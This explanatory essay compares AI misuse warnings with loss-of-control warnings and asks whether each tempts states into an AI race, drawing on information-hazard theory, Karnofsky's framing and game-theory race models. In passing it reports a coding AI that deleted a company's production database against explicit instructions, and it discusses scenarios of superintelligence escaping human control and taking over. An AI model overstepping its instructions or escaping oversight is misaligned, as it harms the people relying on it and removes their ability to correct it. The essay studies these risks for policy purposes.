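# Misuse warnings and loss-of-control warnings about AI: what each tells a state it might gain

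## Two kinds of AI warning and what a government may learn from each

Public warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe two dangers. The first is misuse, in which people use an AI system as a weapon or to help make one. For example, a terrorist cell might get instructions for growing a virus, or an army might use AI to break into a rival's power grid. The second is loss of control, in which the system escapes everyone's control, including that of the company or state that built it. Many of these warnings concern future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them.

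Governments are a main audience for both kinds of warning because they can regulate, police and sign treaties. But they may also want the technology for themselves. An official who hears that AI might let an enemy win a war learns about a danger and also about a source of power. Some people who work on AI risk therefore suspect that warnings about hostile users tempt states to get the capability first, while warnings about uncontrollable systems do not, since a state gains little from AI it cannot control.

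### The two warnings defined

A *misuse warning* is a warning that people will deliberately use AI to do great harm. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of AI scientists, issued one in London in April 2026. As *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) summarises it, AI systems are getting better at tasks such as pathogen design, which lowers the expertise needed to misuse biology.

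A *loss-of-control warning* is a warning that an AI system will act against the will of everyone, including its builders. In the 2025 revision of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre warns that superintelligence is by its nature something no human institution can reliably control, and that companies and nations that expect to hold its power are "dangerously wrong".

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. On loss of control, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged from research published before December 2025 that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. They found that experts disagreed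 widely about the future, with some thinking human extinction plausible and others thinking such outcomes implausible. A government that meets both warnings can therefore cite the companies' own conduct in support of the misuse warning, but will find experts divided over loss of control.

A government will usually encounter both kinds of warning together. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, listed misuse and problems of control side by side, and Bengio and colleagues cover both in a single chapter on risks. Grouping them is sensible for readers but makes it harder to tell later which warning a government reacted to.

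### Cases that fall between them

The definitions classify warnings by whether a human or the AI is directing the action, because the harms overlap. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough for a rough estimate of economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, one large war and one cybersecurity incident. Misuse warnings commonly describe the same events, but with a human responsible. A warning about a rogue AI hacking a bank therefore belongs under loss of control, though a minister who skims the headline may conclude that AI would make a good cyberweapon.

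A state that uses AI to seize power over others is a case of misuse, even if the result looks like a machine takeover, because people are directing the AI. This mixed case matters most for what states might want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some writers expect the first state or group to reach superintelligence to be able to take over the world. The paper adds that this possibility could set off an arms race and an intense security dilemma, a spiral in which each state's efforts to protect itself frighten the others.

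Someone might also set an AI system loose on purpose. Bengio and colleagues mention several motives, including malice, the belief that less human control over AI would be good, and an ethical wish to free systems to which people have grown attached. Such a release does not fit cleanly under the definition of either misuse or loss of control. For a state weighing its gains, it is closer to loss of control, because whoever releases the system cannot count on directing it afterwards.

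The term "loss of control" has several meanings, so a government could misunderstand a warning that uses it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses it for people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues argue that this definition might already cover some current incidents, such as a coding system that deleted a company's production database against explicit instructions. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A government thinking of the database incident could reasonably conclude that it faces an engineering fault that its own engineers will fix. Stix and colleagues also found that in defence documents the phrase can mean an adversary taking control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. An officer used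 to that meaning could hear a loss-of-control warning as a warning about an enemy.

### Information hazards

A truthful warning can be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms in which such information can travel, and three of them matter here.

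A *data hazard* is specific information that could be used to cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without such details. The idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Demonstrating that the bomb works helps in the same way, because it shows others that the effort can succeed.

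An *attention hazard* can arise even when the idea and the data are already public. Bostrom's explanation turns on search. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to find the few that would serve him best. Whoever singles out a handful of especially potent ones does part of that searching for him. If a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viral attack, they may signal that viruses are a more promising field than conventional explosives, and the better they identify their country's worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. (Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme is the case that people usually bring up here.)

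Public warnings about AI seldom contain dangerous data. The idea that a chatbot might help a novice make a pathogen was perhaps an idea hazard for the first people who heard it, but an international report now prints it in its summary, so the remaining hazard is mostly the attention that warnings draw. Loss-of-control warnings draw attention too, because a speaker explaining why a superintelligent system might escape first has to persuade the audience that it would be enormously capable. Any difference between the two kinds of warning must therefore come from what listeners think they could do with the AI. Holden Karnofsky makes this point by contrasting a competition frame (who builds powerful AI first?) with a caution frame (does building it in haste harm everyone?).

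Bostrom's scheme has two limits. He set out to catalogue the ways information can cause harm and expressly did not estimate how common or serious they are, so his naming of attention hazard is no evidence that AI warnings create much of it. He also considered only true information, whereas a mistaken warning can move people just as well. He notes that many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would build one first, a fear that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be unfounded. Staying silent does not solve the problem either, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

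### The prize reading and three ways to act on it

The *prize reading* of a warning about a capability treats it as a reason to get that capability before others do. *Keep the Future Human* describes military and national security leaders meeting in private about an extraordinarily potent and risky technology and focusing on "how do we get this first?" The essay cites no minutes or testimony for this, so it is a conjecture, though a believable one. The essay more usefully points out that this reasoning assumes the state that develops AGI will be able to control it. Misuse warnings depend on that assumption, because the villain in them gets the system to do what he wants. A loss-of-control warning contradicts it, though a listener may accept that the system would be powerful and dismiss the rest.

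A state can act on the prize reading in three ways.

A government can *build* the capability. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This is the clearest proposal of this kind, but it was only a recommendation, and *Keep the Future Human* notes that the commission gave little justification for it. Eager governments may also overlook Bostrom's point that information from military research leaks, through spies or through rivals watching, so a country may end up fighting against its own inventions.

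A state can *buy or demand access* to a capability that somebody else has built. Private companies train many of the leading models, so a contract or a legal order to hand over a model is likely to be much quicker than a national project. Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to enter higher-stakes settings, including some in defence and sensitive parts of government, citing publications from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the UK Ministry of Defence.

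A state can also deny the capability to others by restricting the sale of advanced chips, requiring companies to block dangerous requests, sabotaging a rival's project, or negotiating a ban that also binds its own laboratories.

Only building a model, or buying or demanding access to one, counts as acquisition. The distinction matters because people who give misuse warnings are often asking for denial. If novices might use a model to make a pathogen, the obvious remedy is to stop the model from helping them, which is roughly what the developers attempted in 2025. Anyone who counted every forceful government response as a step in a race would blame misuse warnings for the opposite of racing.

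Some cases are hard to classify. A government that asks to test a model before release wants access, but possibly only for long enough to learn whether the public needs protecting. Chip restrictions deny a rival something, but they can also be part of a plan to race ahead at home. In such cases, the government's stated motive is a less useful guide than what it can do with AI afterwards that it could not do before.

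### Why the effect of a warning is hard to isolate

If experts issue a warning in spring and a defence ministry signs a contract with an AI company in autumn, the warning may not have caused the contract. Warnings and reasons to buy tend to come from the same event, because a model that answers laboratory questions better is both more dangerous and a better product. Bengio and colleagues list heightened concern about biological weapons among the developments since their previous report, alongside weekly use of leading AI systems by at least 700 million people and announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The ministry may have reacted to the warning, to the product, or to other buyers adopting it.

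Rivals can want an AI capability even if nobody has warned about it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that when an AI-enabled capability works in a war outside the direct contest between great powers, the demonstration creates demand among rivals. If leaders come to think that AI favours the attacker, each side also fears that waiting will give the other the advantage. *Keep the Future Human* describes a commercial feedback loop in which success in AI brings investment, talent and competition, and these bring further success.

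Companies that warn about AI may also be selling it. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* traces how leading AI laboratories and their investors moved, over about two years, from talk of benefits for all humanity to talk of a zero-sum contest that needs support from the national security apparatus. A company that warns of a hostile state getting there first is giving a misuse warning and making a case for its own funding, and if the government later increases its budget, an observer cannot tell which of the two persuaded it. A race may also be the cause of a warning that seems to have started it, because people write warnings when they believe a race has begun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, for example, responds to what it calls a narrative, already established in the United States, that the race is under way.

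Governments' actual reasons are also hard to look up. *Keep the Future Human* observes that states publicly justify the pursuit of AGI by economic and scientific leadership, while their military motives go largely unstated. Nuclear history suggests that better records would help less than one might hope. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan challenged a near-consensus that states build the bomb when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in another way. He complained that this view had survived despite a large literature on how the decisions were actually made. He offered two other explanations. As South Asian Voices, a site on the region's security, summarises them, weapons programmes serve domestic and bureaucratic interests, and weapons, or restraint about them, symbolise a state's modernity and identity. Similarly, an agency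 that already wanted a large computing budget may cite a frightening report about AI to justify it.

Even with full archives, it remains unclear what would have happened without the warning. *How Dangerous?*, a Cato Institute talk on nuclear alarmism, makes this point with the First World War, whose causes scholars still dispute after studying millions of pages of documents.

No single kind of evidence gets around all of this, but seven kinds bear on the question, and their weaknesses differ:

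- Arguments can show what a clear-headed government ought to conclude from a warning, as when *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reasons that racing to superintelligence raises the risks both of great-power conflict and of losing control, but they cannot show that governments reason this way.
- Formal models of a race can show exactly which beliefs about winning and about disaster make haste pay, given numbers that the modeller has chosen.
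- The history of earlier weapons can show that a warning did sometimes set off a programme, though a nuclear bomb does not have a will that might run against its owner's, so the parallel is much better for misuse than for loss of control.
- The wording of warnings can show what a listener was in a position to learn, including who the enemy was supposed to be, and leaves open what the listener took from it.
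- Government decisions after a warning can show whether a state built, bought or denied, and in what order things happened, but only occasionally why.
- Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a message by giving different versions to people at random, and simulation games can show how players reason under pressure, in both cases with participants who do not bear the consequences.
- Diplomacy can show which dangers rival states are willing to name together in public, at a stage when naming them may cost very little.

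## The argument that the kind of danger decides whether a warning invites a race

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, has described how a well-meant warning about AI can lead someone to race to develop it. He did so in a 2023 essay on his blog, Cold Takes, that advised readers which ideas about AI to spread and which to handle with care.

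His example is a conversation in which one friend wants another to worry about AI. The speaker has two points to make: AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes, and building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. He starts with the first point because his friend won't care about careless building until he believes AI could be that powerful. But that point is also easier to understand. The friend accepts it, never quite gets to the danger, and sets out to make sure that people or countries he likes build powerful AI first. The speaker was trying to give him the caution frame, but he has picked up the competition frame.

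Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but that he should not give examples. He was well placed to notice as the head of a large funder of AI safety work, but nobody else can check the cases or count the listeners who reacted by becoming more careful.

### Danger in general and danger to the builder

Karnofsky was wary of spreading two messages on their own. One is that powerful AI matters enormously and may arrive soon. The other is that AI is dangerous to the world, when the speaker does not explain how or focuses on the risks that are easiest to understand. People tend to hear "dangerous" as "powerful and important", so either message can make a listener want to build AI.

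He much preferred the message that an AI system might harm the people who built it. He thought a listener who accepts this has less reason to race to build AI first and more reason to move slowly and cooperate. He wanted speakers to explain how an AI system could end up with dangerous goals of its own, because the claim alone sounds like science fiction. He also feared that if companies train away the visible misbehaviour, people with only a rough idea of the danger may decide that the experts exaggerated it and call for developing AI at full speed.

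He worried most about officials, especially those in national security. He saw government culture as unusually preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries, and expected the reaction to be "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". He thought officials cared much less about dangers, such as pandemics, that threaten their country only because they threaten the whole world. Loss-of-control warnings describe that sort of danger, so if he is right, an official who hears one might feel no temptation to race but still do nothing about the danger.

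In an earlier essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Cold Takes, 2021), Karnofsky gave reasons to expect the competition frame to win. He argued that people get more excited about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about sparing everyone a bad outcome, and that they are overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up one's own country's AI is lucrative, while caution seldom is. People also find it easier to fear falling behind a frightening rival than to fear misaligned AI, meaning AI with objectives its makers did not intend. None of these reasons depends on how a speaker words a warning, which suggests that careful wording has limited effect.

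Karnofsky's distinction is not quite the same as the one between misuse and loss of control. His caution frame also covers people who race to seize power and lock in their own values using AI that obeys them perfectly. He also contrasted danger to the builder with danger in general, without singling out misuse warnings. Applying his point to those warnings requires the further premise that they describe a danger to people other than the system's owner.

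### The argument in steps

With that step added, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state has a reason to acquire a capability if it expects to be able to direct it, and expects to be safer or stronger with it than without it.
2. A misuse warning describes a capability that somebody successfully directs against others.
3. A loss-of-control warning describes a system that nobody can direct and that harms its builder along with everyone else.
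4. Officials believe the warnings they hear, and take in the whole of each one.
5. So a misuse warning gives a state a reason to acquire the capability, and a loss-of-control warning does not.

The conclusion is about reasons, and a state may have a reason to do something but never do it because it is illegal, expensive or beyond its engineers' abilities. Formal race models use numbers to compare the strength of such reasons, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does.

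The friend in Karnofsky's story does not fit the fourth step, since he took in only half of what he heard. A warning can start a race in two ways. A listener may mishear a warning about haste, as the friend did, and better explanation helps with that. It does not help with the second way, in which an official may understand a misuse warning perfectly and still want the capability, because nothing in the warning suggests that the capability would fail him.

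### Five questions about four dangers

The first three steps depend on what a capability would do for its owner, which varies a good deal among the things people warn about. The table compares four of them on five questions.

| Question | AI-aided bioweapon | AI-aided cyberattack | Rival state with obedient superintelligence | Superintelligence nobody controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner aim it? | Poorly, if the disease is contagious | Usually | Yes, by assumption | No |
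| Does owning it protect against others who have it? | Hardly | Partly | Perhaps | No |
| Does the harm fall on the builder? | It can | Seldom | Not directly, though its citizens may lose power | Yes |
| Is it useful short of catastrophe? | The weapon barely, the biological skill very | Yes | Yes | No, though weaker systems on the way are |
| Is possession lawful? | The weapon no, the AI model yes | Generally, for states | Yes | Yes |

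A contagious germ can spread across borders, and stockpiling it does not help people a terrorist has infected. Vaccines and early detection protect people, so a government that fears an attack has a reason to want AI that is good at biology but little reason to want the weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but not AI models that might help someone make them, and a health ministry could buy such a model openly.

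AI for cyberattack is much more tempting to states. A system that finds weaknesses in a rival's software can also find them in its owner's, where engineers can repair them. It is useful for spying in peacetime, and no treaty forbids a state to have one. An official who hears a warning about AI-aided hacking therefore learns of something his own side could use the same week, for attack or defence.

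The "perhaps" in the table for a rival with obedient superintelligence reflects a real dispute. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* that a lead of a few months could amount to hundreds of years of technology, and compares the resulting advantage to that of the few smallish European states that took over much of the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports fears that such a system could find a nuclear power's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile, removing the threat of retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper also cites, thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead. If the doubters are right, a state would gain less than it seems, but a government that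 fears a first strike may act before it knows whether they are.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a system strong enough to give a state dominance abroad would also give whoever controls it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks and balances could survive. That would harm most voters, but an unscrupulous leader might find it attractive.

Nobody would choose to own an uncontrolled superintelligence. But every weaker system on the way to it might be worth having, and a state could benefit from each until it built one it could not control. This weakens the argument's third step, which is true of the final system but not of the weaker ones before it. No treaty forbids building any of these systems.

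An AI-aided bioweapon is more like uncontrolled superintelligence than like an AI-aided cyberattack, in that it is hard to aim, gives little protection and can harm its maker. Yet warnings about it are misuse warnings, so the division into misuse and loss of control is too coarse to predict well which warnings would tempt a state. Of the three misuse dangers, cyberattack and a rival's obedient superintelligence look like the ones that would make a government want the capability for itself.

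### The belief that only careless builders lose control

An official can accept a loss-of-control warning in full and still believe it applies only to other countries. He may think that accidents happen to reckless engineers and that his own country's engineers are not reckless. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, comes close to this position. It recognises the danger to the winner but still urges the Free World to "win the AGI race and avert existential risks that remain for any winner".

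Such an official can find experts who agree with him. Karnofsky's 2021 essay reported an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that misaligned AI would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. Those who expect control to be easy tend to ask mainly who will build advanced AI first.

Even a cautious person can end up arguing for speed. In the same essay Karnofsky noted that someone might want one country to hurry until it had a lead large enough to let it slow down. Four years later, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview that the careers organisation recorded in July 2025, he said that he hoped the United States would keep its lead. One of his reasons was that a country well ahead could offer its rivals a deal not to race, whereas between equals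 a single defector might win. He did not want anyone to use the lead to crush other countries. (He works for an American AI company that his wife co-founded, so he has a large financial stake in that lead.)

*The Manhattan Trap* contains the best reply to the confident official, because it starts from his own belief that the first state with superintelligence could defeat any other military. Such a system could also defeat its builder's military, so losing control of it would threaten that state's survival. The paper takes no position on how likely this is. It adds that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise, and that the risk of losing control is, in theory, highest when growth is that fast. A race then shortens the time available for developing controls, so a builder careful enough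 to keep control might well be too slow to win.

This is a strong reply to a state that wants total military dominance, but a state that only wants a better economy and better weapons than its neighbours can dismiss it. The paper treats the pursuit of a general technological lead, which it called the dominant view in American politics in 2024, as separate from a race to superintelligence.

Aguirre goes further in a later essay, *Control Inversion*, where he writes that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". He says meaningful control requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that this is essentially unattainable with superintelligence, partly because control is a contest and the system would be faster and better at strategy. An official who believed him would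 see no advantage in being more careful than a rival. But this is a strong claim, and a speaker who says only that people *could* lose control leaves open that a careful state could keep control and win.

The objection shows that a loss-of-control warning can fail to restrain a state, not that it tempts the state to race. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky rejected the common picture of AI companies that all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. He said many of the people involved do not want to slow down, because they do not believe in the risks or perhaps do not care about them. Someone like that who ignores a loss-of-control warning was already racing. To show that the warning made matters worse, a critic has to find something in it that would attract someone who was not already racing.

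### The power that a loss-of-control warning has to claim

A state could see something to gain in a loss-of-control warning, because such a warning has to claim that the system is powerful. Karnofsky's account of how AI could defeat humanity, which *Transformative AI issues* repeats, describes abilities a defence planner could want, including hacking into software across the world, generating vast wealth quickly and developing weapons that are cheap to build and strong enough to overpower human militaries.

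The reply is that the system would hold the power and its owner could not use it. On that view, each item on the list is a reason for restraint, because the more a system can do, the more a state has to fear from losing control of it. The reply works for a listener who takes in both halves of the warning, but the friend in Karnofsky's story took in only the half about power. Karnofsky's account of how warnings go wrong therefore applies to the warning he recommends.

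He knew this and tried to allow for it in *The Most Important Century*, his series of essays arguing that transformative AI might arrive within decades. He introduced misaligned AI before discussing how soon powerful AI might come. He chose a title about a century because he expected it to excite the people he wanted to reach more than the people he worried about. He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them. He did not claim to have got all the trade-offs right, but he thought raising awareness had been worth it overall. Without it, he thought, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been working on the problem.

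Others draw the opposite lesson about how to deliver warnings. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, urges people to be completely candid about their fears. Karnofsky pointed to writing that tries to persuade policymakers that "superiority is not synonymous with security", which puts the point in language they already use.

The claim that AI will be powerful probably does less harm now than it did when he was writing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that already thinks so learns nothing new from the claim. But it may not have heard, or taken seriously, the warning that the winner might be unable to control what it has built. A misuse warning gives that government no comparable reason for doubt.

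### Terrorists, and the case for restriction

A misuse warning need not make anyone want the capability. The usual warning about AI and biology concerns uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools, and the person in question is usually a novice. A state with its own microbiologists gains little from a model that brings an amateur closer to their standard. Restriction is the natural response, as it was for the developers who added safeguards in 2025. (A system that could invent pathogens beyond the reach of experts would be another matter, and some analysts already warn of one.)

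Karnofsky worries about racing, but he accepts that AI could spread too widely as well as become too concentrated. He cites Bostrom's imagined future in which home biology tools let anybody with basic training kill millions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) connects the spread of AI to loss of control. If powerful systems reach terrorists and rogue states, some may misuse them, and even a model that is useless as a weapon may help them do their own advanced AI research. The more groups that can do such research, the harder it is to arrange a pause among them. Limits that a government imposes out of fear of terrorists could therefore also reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

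This objection seriously weakens the argument. The argument's defenders can reply, at most, that a government can restrict others' access to a capability while acquiring it for itself. A government that allows only approved users will probably approve its own agencies first. That may give an intelligence service a new capability, but it falls well short of a race with another country.

The argument is stronger when the feared misuser is a hostile state, and who the misuser is often matters more than the technology in the warning. A government can order its own companies to refuse a terrorist's requests, but it cannot give orders to a foreign government's laboratory. Its options there are export controls, sabotage, a treaty or a system of its own.

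## What game-theory models of an AI race say about each warning

When the feared misuser is a rival state, the outcome of a government's choice also depends on what the rival does. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A modeller writes down how much each side wants to win and how much it fears disaster, then works out which pairs of choices are stable, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

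People who think a ban on superintelligence is unrealistic often assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues tested that assumption with a game-theory model. The model has separate numbers for the fear of losing to a rival and the fear of losing control, so it suits comparing the two warnings. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

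### Two states, four numbers

In the model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Two of its numbers correspond to the two warnings:

- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W. If W is 0, the loser shares fully in the benefits, and if W is 1, it gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is what every state loses if the winner's system escapes control. Since a safe win is worth 1, a C of 5 means that the disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

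The model also includes a capability gap, which is how far one state is ahead, and technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins. Uncertainty there works more like luck, making a lead or a burst of speed matter less as it increases.

A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing the catastrophe, a figure that the paper draws from surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses works more slowly and takes every precaution, and if it wins, nothing goes wrong. So even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. (The model therefore has no room for a warning as strong as Aguirre's, that control is essentially unattainable, because on his view no amount of care would bring the risk to zero.)

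Depending on the numbers, the states end up in one of four situations:

- *Safe Harmony*: each fears disaster enough to pause whatever the other does.
- *Preemption*: racing is the only stable outcome, even if both states know that it may end in ruin.
- *Trust*: both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- *Subversion*: the leading state pauses, and the one behind races to overtake it.

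A warning that a hostile state will dominate the world with an obedient superintelligence raises W, since it describes a loser left with nothing. A loss-of-control warning raises C, but it can also raise W because it has to describe a very powerful system. The model doesn't cover warnings about terrorists, since it includes only two states. It also fits warnings about AI-aided hacking poorly, because a hacking tool is useful long before anybody wins and the model has only a single prize at the end.

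### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative arithmetic on the paper's formulas, not results that Roussel and colleagues report. Suppose that the two states are equally capable, so that each has an even chance if they make the same choice, and that a state racing alone wins 90% of the time. One state's average payoff is then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 1 − 0.5W | 0.865 − 0.765W − 0.135C |
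| State races | 0.865 − 0.1W − 0.135C | 0.85 − 0.425W − 0.15C |

The bottom left entry, for example, is the expected payoff for a state that races while its rival pauses. The state wins 90% of the time. If it wins, it has an 85% chance of keeping control, for a payoff of 1, and a 15% chance of losing control, for a payoff of −C. In the other 10% of cases, the rival wins safely and the state's payoff is 1 − W.

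Pausing is the better choice once C exceeds 2.96W − 1 if the rival pauses, or 22.7W − 1 if the rival races. The next table gives these thresholds for two values of W, followed by two cases with the amounts of luck that Roussel and colleagues use in their charts.

| Winner's advantage | How often a lone racer wins | C needed if the rival pauses | C needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% | 0.19 | 8.1 |
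| 1 | 90% | 1.96 | 21.7 |
| 1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.76 | 2.2 |

A government that puts W at 0.4 and C at 1 will pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, which is the Trust situation. If its advisers then persuade it that the rival would use superintelligence to subjugate it, and W rises to 1, racing becomes better whatever the rival does. The risk of catastrophe is still 15% if it races and wins, but the government accepts it, much as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that officials will tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control when falling behind looks unacceptable. If a loss-of-control warning then raises C to 3, the government is back in the Trust situation. To make it pause while its rival races, the warning would have to raise C to about 22.

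The thresholds are so far apart because pausing alone achieves very little. A state that pauses while its rival races cuts the total chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, since the rival will probably win and may lose control itself. Pausing also cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 10%. In this model, then, fear of losing control can turn a forced race into a coordination problem, but a state whose rival keeps racing will stop only if that fear is enormous.

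A loss-of-control warning has to describe how powerful AI could be, which can raise W as well as C. In the formulas, when the rival is pausing, every 0.1 that the warning adds to W cancels about 0.3 of what it adds to C. A warning that impresses its audience more than it frightens them could therefore make racing more likely. But W cannot exceed 1, so neither warning can raise it further for a government that already believes the winner takes everything, while C has no upper limit.

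When luck reduces a lone racer's advantage, as in the last two rows, it takes less fear to make a state pause. Roussel and colleagues conclude that confidence in the feasibility of superintelligence encourages racing. If so, any warning that describes superintelligence as close and certain does some harm, whether it is about misuse or loss of control.

When the states are unequal, the same warning can lead one to pause and the other to race. If W is 1 and the leader would win 95% of races in which both made the same choice, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once C passes about 1.3. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 4.6, because the leader's pause gives it a better chance of winning.

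### Whether trust is enough

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the race is a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the Trust situation. It assumes that states care most about survival, which a race would endanger, so each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would too.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* depends less on the size of the danger than Roussel's does, because holding back means something different in each paper. In *The Manhattan Trap* it means that nobody builds superintelligence, so a state that only wants to survive gives up nothing, and any appreciable risk is reason enough to hold back. In the Roussel model a pause only makes the contest safer, and an equally matched state still loses half the time. If two such states regard subjection to a rival as equally bad as human extinction, as Katzke and Futerman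 assume, the chance of catastrophe from racing in the worked example would have to exceed 44%, rather than 15%, before they preferred to pause together. A loss-of-control warning should therefore give states more reason to accept a lasting ban than a temporary slowdown.

*The Manhattan Trap* also gives an example of a state that believes the warning and builds anyway. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A Chinese superintelligence would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the United States considers equally bad, so it builds. A loss-of-control warning would have to double the 10% to change this decision, whereas a treaty that the United States could verify would lower the 20%.

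Katzke and Futerman add that such checks need not be perfect. A state has to be confident enough that its rival is complying, and the worse a race would be, the less confidence it needs. In the worked example, with W at 1 and C at 3, a state should pause only if it is at least 67% sure that its rival will. If C is 10, it needs to be only 14% sure. A rival-state warning raises W, which increases the confidence required. With C at 3, raising W from 0.4 to 1 increases it from 17% to 67%. The warning probably also makes the rival seem less trustworthy, which the formulas leave out.

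In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung, who also co-wrote the Roussel paper, and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain. A model in which both sides choose once, at the same time, cannot capture the first effect.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If firms respond only to their current positions, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. At moderate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. When firms pace, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and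 waits for the other firm to catch up.

This result is more favorable to loss-of-control warnings than the Roussel model's, because enough fear can end the race without any agreement. Much of the difference arises because a firm that pauses can see its rival's progress and restart at any time, so it doesn't depend entirely on the rival's good faith. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, pacing became harder to sustain. They wrote about firms but think their results might apply to the United States and China. The results fit states less well, since a state can hide a military project for longer than a company can usually hold back a product.

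### When everybody shares the disaster

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much gloomier result that fear of a shared disaster does not restrain racing states. Tan compares the payoff of the state that deploys AGI first with that of the state it beats. Both suffer equally if the system proves uncontrollable, so the disaster cancels out, leaving only the prize and the cost of building. Suppose that building costs 1, that the chance of keeping control is 50% and that the winner takes everything. Each state then deploys once the prize is worth more than 2, whether the harm from the disaster would be 10 or 100. A state with no rival would wait until the prize was worth 12 or 102 respectively. Tan calls the range in between, where states deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region", and a worse disaster makes it wider.

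The worked example shows a milder version of the same effect. Against a racing rival, C barely matters because catastrophe is almost as likely whether or not the state races too, and if a lone racer were certain to win, C would not matter at all. So Roussel and Tan disagree mainly about whether a state can still expect its rival to hold back. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, and contrasts this with a model from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which states choose before the race begins and a large enough fear of misaligned AI makes mutual restraint stable. If both models are right, loss-of-control warnings have little effect unless they come before the race begins. But Tan's model favours haste, because the comparison that triggers deployment leaves out the possibility that both states keep waiting, even though more time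 for safety research improves the chance of keeping control.

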